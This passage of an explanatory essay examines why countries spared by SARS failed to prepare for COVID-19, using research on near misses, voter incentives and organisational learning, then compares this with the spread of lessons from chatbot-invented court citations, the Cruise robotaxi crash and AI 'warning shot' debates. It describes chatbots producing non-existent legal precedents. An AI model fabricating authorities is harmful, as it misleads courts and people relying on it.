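Another possibility is that Japan learned from its neighbours. Sachs points out that WHO's Western Pacific office coordinates a regional strategy for emerging diseases, which he traces to SARS and other epidemics. The region includes Japan, Australia and New Zealand as well as China, Singapore and Vietnam. If the strategy changed how Japan prepared, then Japan learned from other countries' experience, which Western countries failed to do. But Sachs offers no evidence of what Japan changed because of it.

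*The pursuit of equity in COVID-19 policy and policymaking*, a review of earlier research, describes work that counts Japan among five early successes in East Asia but credits SARS and MERS with preparing only the other four. The review also quotes a suggestion that policy lessons may "stick" only when a country has lived through them. Japan's low death rate shows that a country could get through the first wave with few deaths and no such experience. It does not disprove the suggestion, since the low rate may owe little to lessons of any kind.

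### Age, culture, trust and timing

COVID-19 was far more dangerous for old people, so a young country could have few deaths even without a good response. This matters when comparing Africa with Europe, but much less when comparing rich countries. Sachs adjusted for age and other structural differences, including existing illness, health care and international travel, and still found far fewer deaths in the Asia-Pacific region than around the North Atlantic. In January 2021 the average daily death rate was 0.18 per million in the Asia-Pacific group and 7.6 per million in the North Atlantic group. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, describe the variation between countries as incompletely explained.

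Sachs attributes part of the difference to individualism, which he thinks made people in the West less willing to accept masks and quarantine. On an individualism scale from 0 to 100, the Asia-Pacific countries in his comparison average 38 and the North Atlantic countries 65. But Australia scores 90 and New Zealand 79, and both did as well as their Asian neighbours. Portugal, the least individualist of the North Atlantic countries, had about 30 times as many deaths per million as Australia by mid-May 2020.

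Trust in government is no more reliable an explanation, since Hong Kong had little of it and still had few deaths in the first wave. Trust in tracers may matter more. In a survey that Sachs cites, 4% of people in Vietnam said they would refuse to give tracers the names of their contacts, compared with 21% in the United States, 21% in Germany and 25% in France. However, Germany did much better than the United States and France in the spring of 2020.

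Having their first COVID-19 cases later should have helped many of the spared countries. *Timing of non-pharmaceutical interventions to mitigate COVID-19 transmission and their effects* found that countries with a later first case were more likely to adopt restrictions, perhaps because they had time to prepare. East Asian governments had less warning than almost any others, which makes their results more impressive and SARS experience a more plausible part of the explanation, since they had that experience before COVID-19 appeared.

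By the summer of 2020, every government had had time to study East Asia's methods. In June the UK and the European Union were finding only about ten new cases per million people a day, few enough for tracers to follow. Sachs says that North Atlantic countries did not greatly expand testing, tracing and quarantine. That is too sweeping for the UK, which had just launched an expensive tracing service. Even so, a second, larger wave hit Europe and the United States that autumn.

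## Why the lessons did not cross borders

Officials in several spared countries wrote down much of what they needed to learn from SARS but did not put it into practice. Research on accidents, elections and organisations offers five possible reasons. People may dismiss a foreign disaster as irrelevant, or take their own lucky escape as proof that they are safe. Politicians may gain little from preventing disasters. Acting on a lesson may be nobody's job and have no budget. Or the disaster may be hard to interpret, as SARS was, because ordinary public health measures had stopped it. Each reason fits some of the countries well and others badly.

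### Distancing through differencing

Richard Cook and David Woods, who study why complex systems fail, call it "distancing through differencing" when people dismiss someone else's accident by focusing on how they differ from those involved. Their main example is a fire at an American high-technology factory, which *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Dekker and colleagues, 2010) describes in detail.

The fire broke out during maintenance on an expensive machine, and automatic systems put it out. Nobody was hurt, but the cost may have exceeded a million dollars. When the company searched its files, it found that a very similar fire had occurred earlier that year at a plant in another country. The formal report on that fire had been slow and incomplete, but the American plant's safety staff had heard about the fire informally as soon as it happened. They had decided that it "couldn't happen here" because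 the other plant was abroad, used a slightly different model of the machine and had different systems for containing fires.

The factory's workers had assumed that their foreign colleagues were less skilled and less careful. When a fire happened locally, people on other shifts said the same about the shift that had the fire, although one of the workers involved was among the more skilled. The company took safety seriously and had an excellent record, which was part of the problem. Fires with this chemical had become so rare that many operators had never seen one, and most of those who had were now managers.

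One of the company's remedies was to circulate accident reports faster. Woods and colleagues point out that this does nothing to stop people from dismissing the reports. The same objection applies to the revised International Health Regulations, the main international reform after SARS, which sped up news of outbreaks but did much less to make governments act on it.

In early 2020, some Western experts thought China was too different to be a model. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist who advised the British government, later told *The Times* that he and his colleagues had thought Europe could not get away with a lockdown like the one in China, a one-party state, until Italy imposed one. Hantrais and MacGregor, in *Containing COVID, part 3*, suggest that "Western-centrism" may partly explain why the West was unprepared. They add that Western researchers and policymakers had turned their attention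 from infections to conditions such as diabetes and obesity. But New Zealand, also a Western country, changed its strategy because of what China had achieved.

The documents that officials wrote before 2020 also rarely dismiss these outbreaks as a problem for other countries. CDC wrote that the United States was clearly susceptible to outbreaks like those in Asia and Toronto. German planners cited Toronto as a warning to rich countries, and England's Chief Medical Officer commissioned Exercise Alice because of South Korea's MERS outbreak. If British officials did think Britain was safer, it probably showed in their planning figures. Exercise Alice assumed 13 contacts per case, although South Korea had quarantined about 90 per case, and the national risk register put deaths from a new disease at 100 at most. A planner could accept that an outbreak might happen in Britain and still assume,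 without giving reasons, that it would be small.

Woods and colleagues also use the Israeli researcher Zvi Lanir's distinction between situational and fundamental surprise. A situational surprise is an unexpected event that leaves people's view of themselves intact, while a fundamental surprise shows that view to be wrong. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was a fundamental surprise for the American nuclear industry, which had regarded safety as a matter of engineering. Several small equipment faults and operators' misreading of the situation combined to cause the accident. Investigators at first rethought how people and machines worked together, but the industry gradually returned to narrower technical fixes.

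SARS was a fundamental surprise for Hong Kong and Toronto, where modern hospitals had spread the disease, but at most a situational one for London or Washington. The lesson of Three Mile Island shrank with time even in the United States, where the accident happened, much as the lesson of SARS did in Canada.

### Near misses as proof of safety

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but by chance did not. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations find it hard to learn from near misses because managers count them as successes. In their first experiment, students and NASA staff and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful space mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the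 one who failed.

Dillon and Tinsley then asked people to make risky choices in a simulated Mars mission. The group that had read about earlier near misses chose the riskier option more often than the group that had not. They felt safer, although the calculated risk had not changed.

Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes similar results for floods and hurricanes, among professional risk experts as well as the public. But people can also read a near miss as a warning. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, presents a study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin in which people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened were more willing to protect themselves.

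The United States fits this explanation best. Its officials credited preparedness for the lack of deaths from SARS, even though CDC's own research soon suggested that luck played a large part. In Ethical Systems' *An Organizational Scholar Explains How to Learn from COVID-19*, Christina Fang, a management researcher at New York University, calls SARS a near miss that the country did not learn from.

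A clean record is still some evidence of safety, but a rough calculation suggests that in this case it was weak evidence. Suppose an American official in 2003 thought the country's defences were equally likely to be perfect or useless. If they were useless, each infected patient would have had a four-in-77 chance of starting a large cluster, the rate researchers later found in Beijing. The country's eight confirmed patients would then have caused no large cluster about 65% of the time. The absence of a large cluster should therefore have raised the official's confidence in perfect defences from 50% to only about 60%.

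Germany fits this pattern less well. It had nine probable cases and no deaths, yet its planners imagined how a similar virus could kill millions of people there. They took the near miss as a warning, but the government still did little. Vancouver General Hospital also took small lapses in infection control seriously before any disaster forced it to.

### Weak political rewards for prevention

Politicians may also neglect prevention because voters do not reward it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004 in 3,141 American counties and similar areas. The president's party won a larger share of the vote where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. From 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of US$3.05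 billion a year on relief and US$195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra estimate that US$1 of preparedness spending prevents about US$15 of damage. In their statistical analysis, 1% more preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged US$47 billion per cycle, so an extra US$6.7 million of spending saved about US$49 million. That is US$7.37 for each dollar within one cycle, and about US$15 once they add the smaller benefits in later years. The estimate is imprecise, since the margin of error on the 0.105% alone gives a range of roughly US$3 to US$27, but even US$3 would be a good return.

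Voters may be indifferent to preparedness partly because it is harder to see than relief, which consists mostly of payments to individuals, who know they have received them. Preparedness may also help only under a later president, and nobody can observe the damage it prevents.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) argue in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that voters do care about prevention. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 Americans, 69% wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20% wanted the reverse. Even among Trump voters and people with little trust in government, most said the government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19. The pandemic may have raised support for prevention in 2021, but a follow-up survey in 2023 again found strong support. Ballot measures on disaster prevention were also as likely to pass as others.

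The two findings can both be true if voters like prevention but rarely hear who funded it. Politicians also seem to misjudge what voters want. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. A politician who believes this has little reason to fund prevention.

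Suffering a disaster does not automatically change voters' minds. Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino found that Americans in places exposed to wildfires or hurricanes were no more willing than others to support spending on preparedness. South Korea's reforms after MERS probably came more from public anger at how the government had handled the outbreak than from the outbreak itself.

Weak electoral rewards for preparedness are consistent with Canada's neglected stockpile and with American funding that rose after 2001 and then fell. They do not explain why Taiwan and South Korea, which also hold competitive elections, kept their systems working. Nor do they explain why Congress approved most of the US$7.1 billion that President Bush requested for pandemic influenza in 2005, two years after SARS. The H5N1 virus had not infected anyone in the United States, so Congress was learning from other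 countries' experience.

American institutions already knew how to fight influenza, which made it easier to fund than SARS. Fang describes a "competency trap", in which an organisation's strength in one area leads it to overlook weaknesses elsewhere. The CDC's influenza division had far more staff working on contagious respiratory diseases than the division that first handled COVID-19. Money for influenza could go to existing experts, vaccine makers and drug companies. There was no comparable industry or profession to ask for money for large-scale contact tracing.

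### Lessons without an owner or a budget

Trevor Kletz, a chemical engineer who spent decades studying industrial accidents, wrote, "Organisations have no memory. Only people have memory, and they move on." The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Learning lessons from major incidents* quotes him to explain why companies need systematic ways of recording and retrieving old lessons.

In Britain, recording lessons was not enough to ensure that they were acted on. Officials did not fill in the column showing who was responsible for each action from Exercise Alice, and the agency that had written down Britain's SARS lessons closed in 2013. Germany's federal government could not name any state that had used the Modi-SARS scenario to assess its own risks. Hong Kong, by contrast, appointed experts to check progress on its SARS inquiry's recommendations. Some lessons did survive in spared countries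 where people's paid work depended on them, as with the American vaccine researchers and Christian Drosten's laboratory in Germany.

New Zealand contained the virus even though its auditors found that nobody was properly accountable for pandemic planning. Unclear accountability also does not explain the American testing failure. The CDC was clearly responsible for making a test, and the problem was that almost nobody else was allowed to make one.

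The chemical plant also shows that making a group responsible for safety may not be enough. The company had put a specialist group in charge, but that group dismissed the fire abroad, and the workers thought its members knew little about conditions in the clean room. South Korea's laboratory task force was better suited to its responsibility because it wrote the testing procedures, practised using them and could see where they fell short.

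The lack of clear responsibility and funding may also be a symptom of the other problems, since a government that really expected an outbreak would probably have given someone the job. But even an official who takes a threat seriously can do little without staff or money, so this lack best explains why Britain had many sensible documents but lacked contact tracers.

### What SARS seemed to prove

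The spared countries also had a more defensible reason for doing little. Health authorities ended the SARS outbreak within about eight months, without a vaccine or an effective drug. An official in London could reasonably conclude that alerts, isolation and contact tracing worked and that Britain already had them. But that official had not seen, as one in Singapore had, how hard these methods were to carry out on a large scale. In Singapore they succeeded only after 33 deaths and great disruption, and the hospitals had few isolation rooms.

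Later events seemed to support the British reading. Nobody reported another case of SARS after 2004, while H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic kept influenza in the news, so planners who focused mostly on influenza were following the recent evidence.

Spared countries also could not easily tell which parts of the East Asian response to copy. Airport fever scanners, isolation hospitals, laboratories and quarantine laws all seemed useful after SARS. In 2020 the scanners were of little use, while laboratories that could expand quickly were essential. A country that had studied SARS carefully could still have bought the wrong equipment.

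This ambiguity is a good explanation for the first decade after SARS, but not for the years after 2015. South Korea's 2015 MERS outbreak showed that one traveller could start a serious coronavirus outbreak in a rich country with modern hospitals, and that the country's public laboratories could not keep up. British officials knew about the outbreak within months and ran an exercise on it. They had less reason for doubt by then, but still added little capacity.

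### When organisations learn from others' disasters

Organisations can learn well from disasters elsewhere under the right conditions. *My Accident or Yours?* (Dahlin and Baum, 2025) studied American freight railways from 1975 to 2001 and found that they learned more from other railways' accidents than from their own. A railway could copy another company's response to an accident, but most of the learning came through outside agencies, which investigated particular accidents and made recommendations, or studied accident patterns across the industry and changed the rules.

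*Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (2007), an earlier paper by the same researchers, found that railways learned more from their own experience when their accident rates were close to the level they aspired to, and benefited more from other railways' experience when their rates moved away from that level. A health agency that believes it is performing as it should may likewise see little need to look abroad.

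Distance also affects how much people learn from others' failures. Kim and Miner (2007), in *Vicarious learning from the failures and near-failures of others*, studied American commercial banks and found that failures and near-failures in a bank's local market helped it survive more than those elsewhere did. Survival is an indirect measure of learning, since a bank may also benefit by gaining a failed rival's customers. But the finding is consistent with European governments mainly following their neighbours in March 2020, and with Vancouver, where many flights and personal ties to Hong Kong made that distant city feel local.

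Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai reported in 2010 that organisations launching rockets into orbit learned more from failed launches than from successful ones, and that what they learned from failure faded more slowly. This may help explain why Taiwan and Singapore remembered SARS for 17 years. Madsen and Desai's 2018 study of large airlines from 1981 to 2011, *No Firm Is an Island*, deals more directly with learning from others. They found that how quickly airlines learned from failures depended on how strongly and actively outside bodies monitored the industry.

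Regulators and accident investigators can overcome several of the obstacles that kept the lessons of SARS from spreading. Investigators reduce the ambiguity by working out which causes of an accident could recur elsewhere. A new rule applies to every company, including those whose managers think the accident could never happen to them. It also gives someone in each company a job to do, and an inspector may check that it is done. A voluntary database of accident summaries, like the one IChemE runs, makes lessons easier to find but leaves companies free to ignore them.

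The SARS inquiries in Hong Kong and Canada wrote recommendations for their own governments, and no international body could require other countries to adopt them. WHO could advise its members, but it could not make Britain recruit contact tracers.

The comparison with companies has limits. Railways use similar equipment under one national regulator, and they have enough accidents for investigators to find patterns. Pandemics are rare, and no inspector can force a sovereign state to build a laboratory. New Zealand also learned from China without a regulator to push it, helped by the report of WHO's mission there. But it did so during an emergency, when the danger was obvious. Outside pressure matters more between emergencies, when nothing else pushes a government to prepare.

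### An illustration: two governments and one foreign disaster

An example with invented numbers shows how two careful governments can hear the same news and reach opposite decisions. Suppose both start out believing that the risk of a disaster is 1% a year, as if they had recorded half a disaster in 50 years. The next year, neither has a disaster, but another country does. Each government adds one year to its record and adds the foreign disaster, multiplied by a weight for how relevant it seems.

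If preparing costs 1 unit a year and would avert a loss of 50 units in a disaster, it is worth the money when the annual risk of disaster is above 1/50, or 2%.

| Weight given to the foreign disaster | Events and years on record | Estimated annual risk | Prepare? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same as a disaster at home) | 1.5 in 51 | 2.9% | Yes |
| 0.5 | 1.0 in 51 | 1.96% | No, but only just |
| 0.1 | 0.6 in 51 | 1.2% | No |
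| 0 | 0.5 in 51 | 1.0% | No |

Both governments know about the foreign disaster and calculate correctly, but the one that counts it as a full domestic disaster prepares, while the one that counts it as a tenth of one does not. The decision changes at a weight of about 0.52, so a government prepares only if it considers the foreign disaster at least slightly more than half as relevant as one of its own.

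We can use the same numbers to estimate how long preparation should last. If no other disaster happens, the prepared government's estimate of the risk falls slowly, to 1.5 in 67, or 2.2%, after 17 years, and reaches 2% only after 25. A country in this position that let its defences decay within 17 years, as Canada did after SARS, could not justify that by the lack of new disasters alone.

Political rewards can also change the decision. If ministers expect credit for only half the loss they avert, they will prepare only when the risk is above 4%. Neither government then prepares, although one correctly believes that preparing would benefit the country.

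### When discounting foreign evidence is reasonable

Some foreign disasters are irrelevant. A landlocked country can ignore a tsunami, and New Zealand's remoteness gave it more time than Britain had. Fang describes this as a choice between speed and accuracy. A government that thinks it is exceptional will learn too slowly from others, but one that assumes all countries are alike will copy mistakes and unsuitable measures. Even the countries SARS hit generalised too much from it when they relied on fever checks against COVID-19.

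A useful test is whether a difference affects how the disaster happens. The staff at the chemical plant cited a foreign location and a slightly different machine, but neither difference would have stopped the chemical from catching fire. American officials had a better argument in 2003 when they said their hospitals already used respirators and isolation rooms against tuberculosis, since such precautions could prevent SARS from spreading. Researchers could also check this argument, and the CDC's study showed that many staff had not taken the precautions.

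Governments should also count the countries that escaped, because only disasters make the news. In the example above, suppose there are 30 similar countries and only one has a disaster that year. A government that counts the disaster fully should also count that year in the other 29 countries. This gives 1.5 disasters in 80 years, or about 1.9%, which is just below the threshold. After SARS, however, the same method would have shown a risk that was hard to dismiss. The virus reached 29 countries and territories and caused sizeable outbreaks in six of them, or about one in five, although these outbreaks were not independent because they came from the same virus.

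Doubt that a disaster will happen at home is also a weaker reason to reject cheap precautions than expensive ones. A measure that costs 0.1 units a year and averts a loss of 10 is worthwhile if the annual risk is above 1%, so even the government with an estimate of 1.2% should adopt it. A spared country might reasonably have decided against a 330-bed infectious disease hospital like Singapore's. It had much less excuse for not arranging in advance for private laboratories to join in testing, which South Korea did mainly by changing a law and practising its use.

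## Two AI failures that began in one place: invented court citations and the Cruise robotaxi crash

Two AI failures in 2023 first affected one profession and one city, and both became famous enough for others to learn from. Lawyers in New York gave a court precedents that a chatbot had invented, and a driverless taxi in San Francisco dragged an injured woman along the street. Both did far less harm than SARS, but the precautions needed to prevent a repeat were much cheaper than an isolation hospital. A lawyer can check in minutes whether a case exists, and a robotaxi company can use a software update to change how its cars behave after a crash.

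### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023 his lawyers answered with a filing that cited several court decisions that seemed to support his case. One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had got them from ChatGPT. Judge P. Kevin Castel's order in *Mata v. Avianca* describes what happened next.

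Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. The court could not find them either and demanded copies. Schwartz had already searched for the full text of one decision without success, but he still prepared excerpts. His colleague Peter LoDuca, who had signed the original filing without reading any of the cases, also signed the filing with the excerpts. The two lawyers began to admit the truth only in late May.

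On 22 June Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000. He also ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith, mainly because they stood by the cases after others questioned them. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had owned up promptly. He kept the fine low partly because the publicity had already embarrassed them. The case had reached the front page of the New York Times, according to the legal news site Above the Law.

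So lawyers elsewhere could easily have heard about it. In 2023 the programmer Simon Willison predicted that the story would "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake, but two years later he called that prediction naive (Willison, 2025).

### The first cases in other countries

English regulators noticed Mata quickly. The Bar Standards Board, which regulates barristers, published an article about it in October 2023. The solicitors' regulator warned about invented material in November, judges received their own guidance in December, and the Bar Council followed in January 2024. Sharp (2025), in *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey*, a High Court ruling, lists these warnings and then a selection of cases that happened anyway:

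| Case | Who relied on invented cases | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Ex parte Lee, Texas, July 2023 | A lawyer | The court decided against reporting the lawyer to the state bar |
| Harber, United Kingdom, 2023 | A taxpayer without a lawyer, who had nine decisions from "a friend in a solicitor's office" | The tribunal found that none was genuine |
| Zhang v Chen, Canada, 2024 | A lawyer in a dispute over parenting time | The judge made her pay the extra costs and check her other files before the court |
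| Wikeley, New Zealand, 2024 | A party to an appeal | He withdrew the argument after the other side pointed out the problem |
| Valu, Australia, 2025 | A lawyer in an immigration case | The judge referred the lawyer to the regulator |

The Canadian lawyer wrote to a colleague that she had "no idea" the two cases ChatGPT suggested could be wrong. The Australian judge noted that her court had not yet developed guidelines on AI, although the Supreme Court of New South Wales already had some.

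The Ayinde ruling dealt with two English cases. In one, a very junior barrister representing a homeless man cited five decisions that did not exist. The solicitors called these "cosmetic errors", and the first judge could not establish whether AI was to blame, according to New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025). The other case was an £89.4 million claim against a Qatari bank, with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. The client had done the research with AI tools and search engines, and his solicitor had relied on it without checking. The client's side even cited an invented decision attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

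Victoria Sharp, who gave the ruling, concluded that guidance "on its own is insufficient". She referred lawyers in both cases to their regulators and warned that others risked severe sanctions. She also told the heads of barristers' chambers and law firms to take practical measures, and said that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so. That gave named people a job and a reason to expect questions about it, which the officials who ran Exercise Alice had failed to do. (The ruling also shows how details change as a lesson travels. It reports that Castel fined both lawyers and the firm $5,000 each, when in fact they shared one penalty.)

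Problems with AI continued in English cases after *Ayinde*. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a police officer had asked Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would make the judge weep.

By the autumn of 2026, a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service had also cited an invented precedent to the High Court. A Guardian report quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) traces the citation to an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, a warning about chatbots might not have helped, because lawyers can now come across AI-written legal research without choosing to use a chatbot.

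### What 2,334 cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps the most widely cited count. His database contained 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). About 1,390 were from 2026, more than from all earlier years combined.

The number of cases in Charlotin's database depends on several things besides lawyers' care, so it doesn't prove that nobody learned from Mata. A case enters the database only if someone uses AI to prepare a filing, the AI invents something, the filer fails to notice, the court notices and comments on it, and Charlotin finds the decision. Of these, only the filer's failure to notice shows whether filers have learned to check. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track the wider universe of fake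 citations. It also covers the United States best because American court records are easier to obtain.

Most people had barely heard of ChatGPT when Schwartz used it, and AI use has grown since then. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer used AI, up from 80% a year earlier.

Suppose, for example, that people prepare 5,000 filings with AI in one year, a tenth of the drafts contain an invented case, and the filers miss 40% of these. The courts then receive 200 bad filings. A few years later, people prepare 40,000 filings with AI, and a tenth of the drafts still contain an invented case, but filers now miss only 10% of them. The courts receive 400. The number of bad filings has doubled, even though their share of AI-assisted filings has fallen from 4% to 1% because filers catch more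 of the errors.

The same reasoning applies to the recent fall in cases. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By 23 November he had logged only 117 for the fourth, though he may yet receive more decisions from those weeks. He attributes the decline largely to better AI rather than more careful lawyers, and he does not consider invented citations a major problem.

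However, AI models have not improved steadily. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 legal drafting tasks to eight versions of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false with the early GPT-3.5 models and 1.23% with the best version from mid-2024, but the share rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. If each citation is equally likely to be false, a document with ten citations has a 12% chance of containing at least one false one at the lower rate and a 49% chance at the higher rate. The study tested the free versions, which people without lawyers are especially likely to use. It does not cover models from 2026, so it does not contradict Charlotin's explanation of the recent fall.

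Measuring the rate of invented citations properly would require a random sample of court filings from each year, including years before ChatGPT. Researchers would check every citation, whether or not a judge had complained, and record whether the filer had a lawyer and had used AI. They could then separate growth in AI use from changes in how carefully people check citations. A similar study of scientific papers, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in non-existent references after AI writing tools became common.

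Such an audit of courts now looks feasible. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a summary by Liu and colleagues, reports that an AI agent with access to legal databases caught every non-existent case in their test. The agent was much worse at finding wrong page references, because free databases often lack official page numbers.

### Who carried the lesson to lawyers

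Most of the response to invented citations came from courts, usually one case at a time. Some courts are now making general rules. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a filing must vouch that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes another rule that requires filers to verify that their authorities exist. Lawyers already had a duty not to mislead the court, but such rules make it harder to overlook.

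Law firms' own efforts to prevent such errors have a mixed record. Markus Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a firm that had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The lawyer who chaired its AI subcommittee still filed quotations that did not exist. When someone pointed this out, he removed the quotation marks but left his inaccurate account of the cases in place. The court fined him $2,500 but spared the firm.

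The bigger gap concerns people who represent themselves. Of the 100 confirmed or suspected British cases in Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), 64% involve this group and 18% involve lawyers. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes. They do show that most of these cases fall outside the reach of professional warnings. A regulator can discipline a barrister, and an insurer could ask a law firm how it checks AI research before covering it against negligence claims. Neither has such power over a taxpayer who uses a chatbot. Mrs Harber, the taxpayer in the 2023 case, did not know that free websites publish tribunal decisions.

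Two measures would reach her. Courts could check citations automatically when people file documents, as Liu and colleagues propose, and AI companies could make their free products verify a case before citing it. If Charlotin is right about the recent decline, product changes have already done more than three years of warnings did. These changes protect users who have never heard of Mata, though a worse model could undo the gain.

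### The Cruise crash, October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco and several other American cities. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side collision, so the car tried to pull over with the woman still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

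The next day Cruise met officials from the city, the state and the federal road safety regulator. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, later said that Cruise had shown it the video only up to the car's first stop. Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff tried to play the full video at these meetings but that a poor internet connection interrupted it at some of them. Staff who knew about the dragging did not mention it, hoping the video would show it. Cruise also gave journalists an account that left out the dragging.

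On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how their software responds after a crash, and its chief executive resigned. Federal authorities later fined Cruise for incomplete reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, so the company that had learned most directly from the crash no longer ran a robotaxi service.

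### What other states and rivals did

The California DMV's order applied only to Cruise's operations in that state. Arizona and Texas, where Cruise also carried passengers, let the company decide whether to stop. Texas law at the time did not require a state permit for driverless cars and barred cities from regulating them, so Texas had no permit to suspend. It created a permit system in 2025, when Waymo and Tesla were bringing robotaxis to Austin. Their arrival probably had more to do with the new law than the San Francisco crash two years earlier.

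Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, kept its driverless cars running in San Francisco and opened the service there to everyone in June 2024. This was defensible, since Waymo had different software and nobody had accused it of hiding a crash. But every robotaxi company faced the same central technical question of whether its cars could tell that someone was underneath them before moving. Waymo may have checked this, but Cruise's recall did not require it to, because a recall covers only the manufacturer's own vehicles.

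Insurers could have spread the lesson but had a limited role. California requires companies with driverless cars to show that they can cover US$5 million in damages. That requirement predates the Cruise crash and is the same for every company, so it gives none of them a particular reason to study a rival's mistake. Companies would have such a reason if an insurer charged more for cars without a check for trapped pedestrians.

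Outside investigators and regulators had spread lessons among American freight railways, but after the Cruise crash regulators acted mainly against Cruise. The company lost its permits after officials concluded that it had misled them, so the clearest lesson for its rivals was about disclosure.

### Waymo's freeway pause, November 2026

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a closed construction area, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt and there were no collisions. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

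California restricted Waymo without waiting for an injury, and it banned only the kind of driving that had gone wrong. In 2023 it had suspended Cruise's whole driverless service, three weeks after a woman was badly hurt and after a dispute about what officials had seen. The two cases differ too much to show that the regulator had learned from Cruise, but it did treat a near miss as a warning, which many governments failed to do after SARS.

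In both cases the company applied the restriction in other states too. California had no power over freeways in Arizona or Texas, but Waymo stopped driving on them without waiting for officials there to reach the same conclusion. A company that runs similar software everywhere has a strong reason to assume that a fault in one city exists in the others, and it may also want to avoid further bans. A government can more easily believe that another country's hospitals are different from its own.

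A company can quickly extend such a pause across its own fleet, but the pause does not by itself fix the fault or stop a competitor's cars. This was Waymo's second nationwide freeway pause of 2026, so the first had not prevented further trouble on freeways. A rival whose cars also misread road closures would still have to discover the problem on its own, unless a regulator tested every company's cars for it.

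## If the first serious AI incident strikes one country or sector

The invented court citations and the Cruise crash did limited harm. A serious AI incident, one in which an AI system's behaviour or misuse causes deaths, major disruption or comparable harm, would get far more attention. Some people who worry about advanced AI count on such a "warning shot", a harmful but survivable incident that prompts governments to act before a worse one. COVID-19 made others doubt that governments would respond this way.

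### Krakovna's takeaways from COVID-19

A few months into the pandemic, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, compared it to a slow AI takeoff in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). She used the term for a future in which AI transforms the world gradually, with the world economy doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff sounds safer than a sudden one because people could learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that there was a problem.

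Krakovna pointed out that most governments had the same three advantages with COVID-19 and wasted them all. They had not generalised from SARS. They did not use February 2020 to buy protective equipment and expand testing. In March, some articles were still comparing the virus to influenza. She called her post fairly speculative, but concluded that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved.

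British and German officials drew general lessons from SARS and MERS in their documents, but nobody built what those documents called for. An AI regulator could fail in the same way, by describing a foreign incident accurately and changing nothing.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised three objections. He thought the pandemic had brought many new problems, whereas the causes of AI misbehaviour would stay much the same as systems grew stronger. He also expected governments to have years, not weeks, to respond to AI. Finally, he argued that developers can decide not to release a dangerous system, while nobody can stop new viruses from emerging. After a commenter objected, Shah conceded that countries had failed at familiar problems too, so novelty did not excuse them. His third point is the strongest, because a company can withdraw a model it controls from every country at once, though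 it cannot recall one whose files people have already downloaded.

### Soares on warning shots

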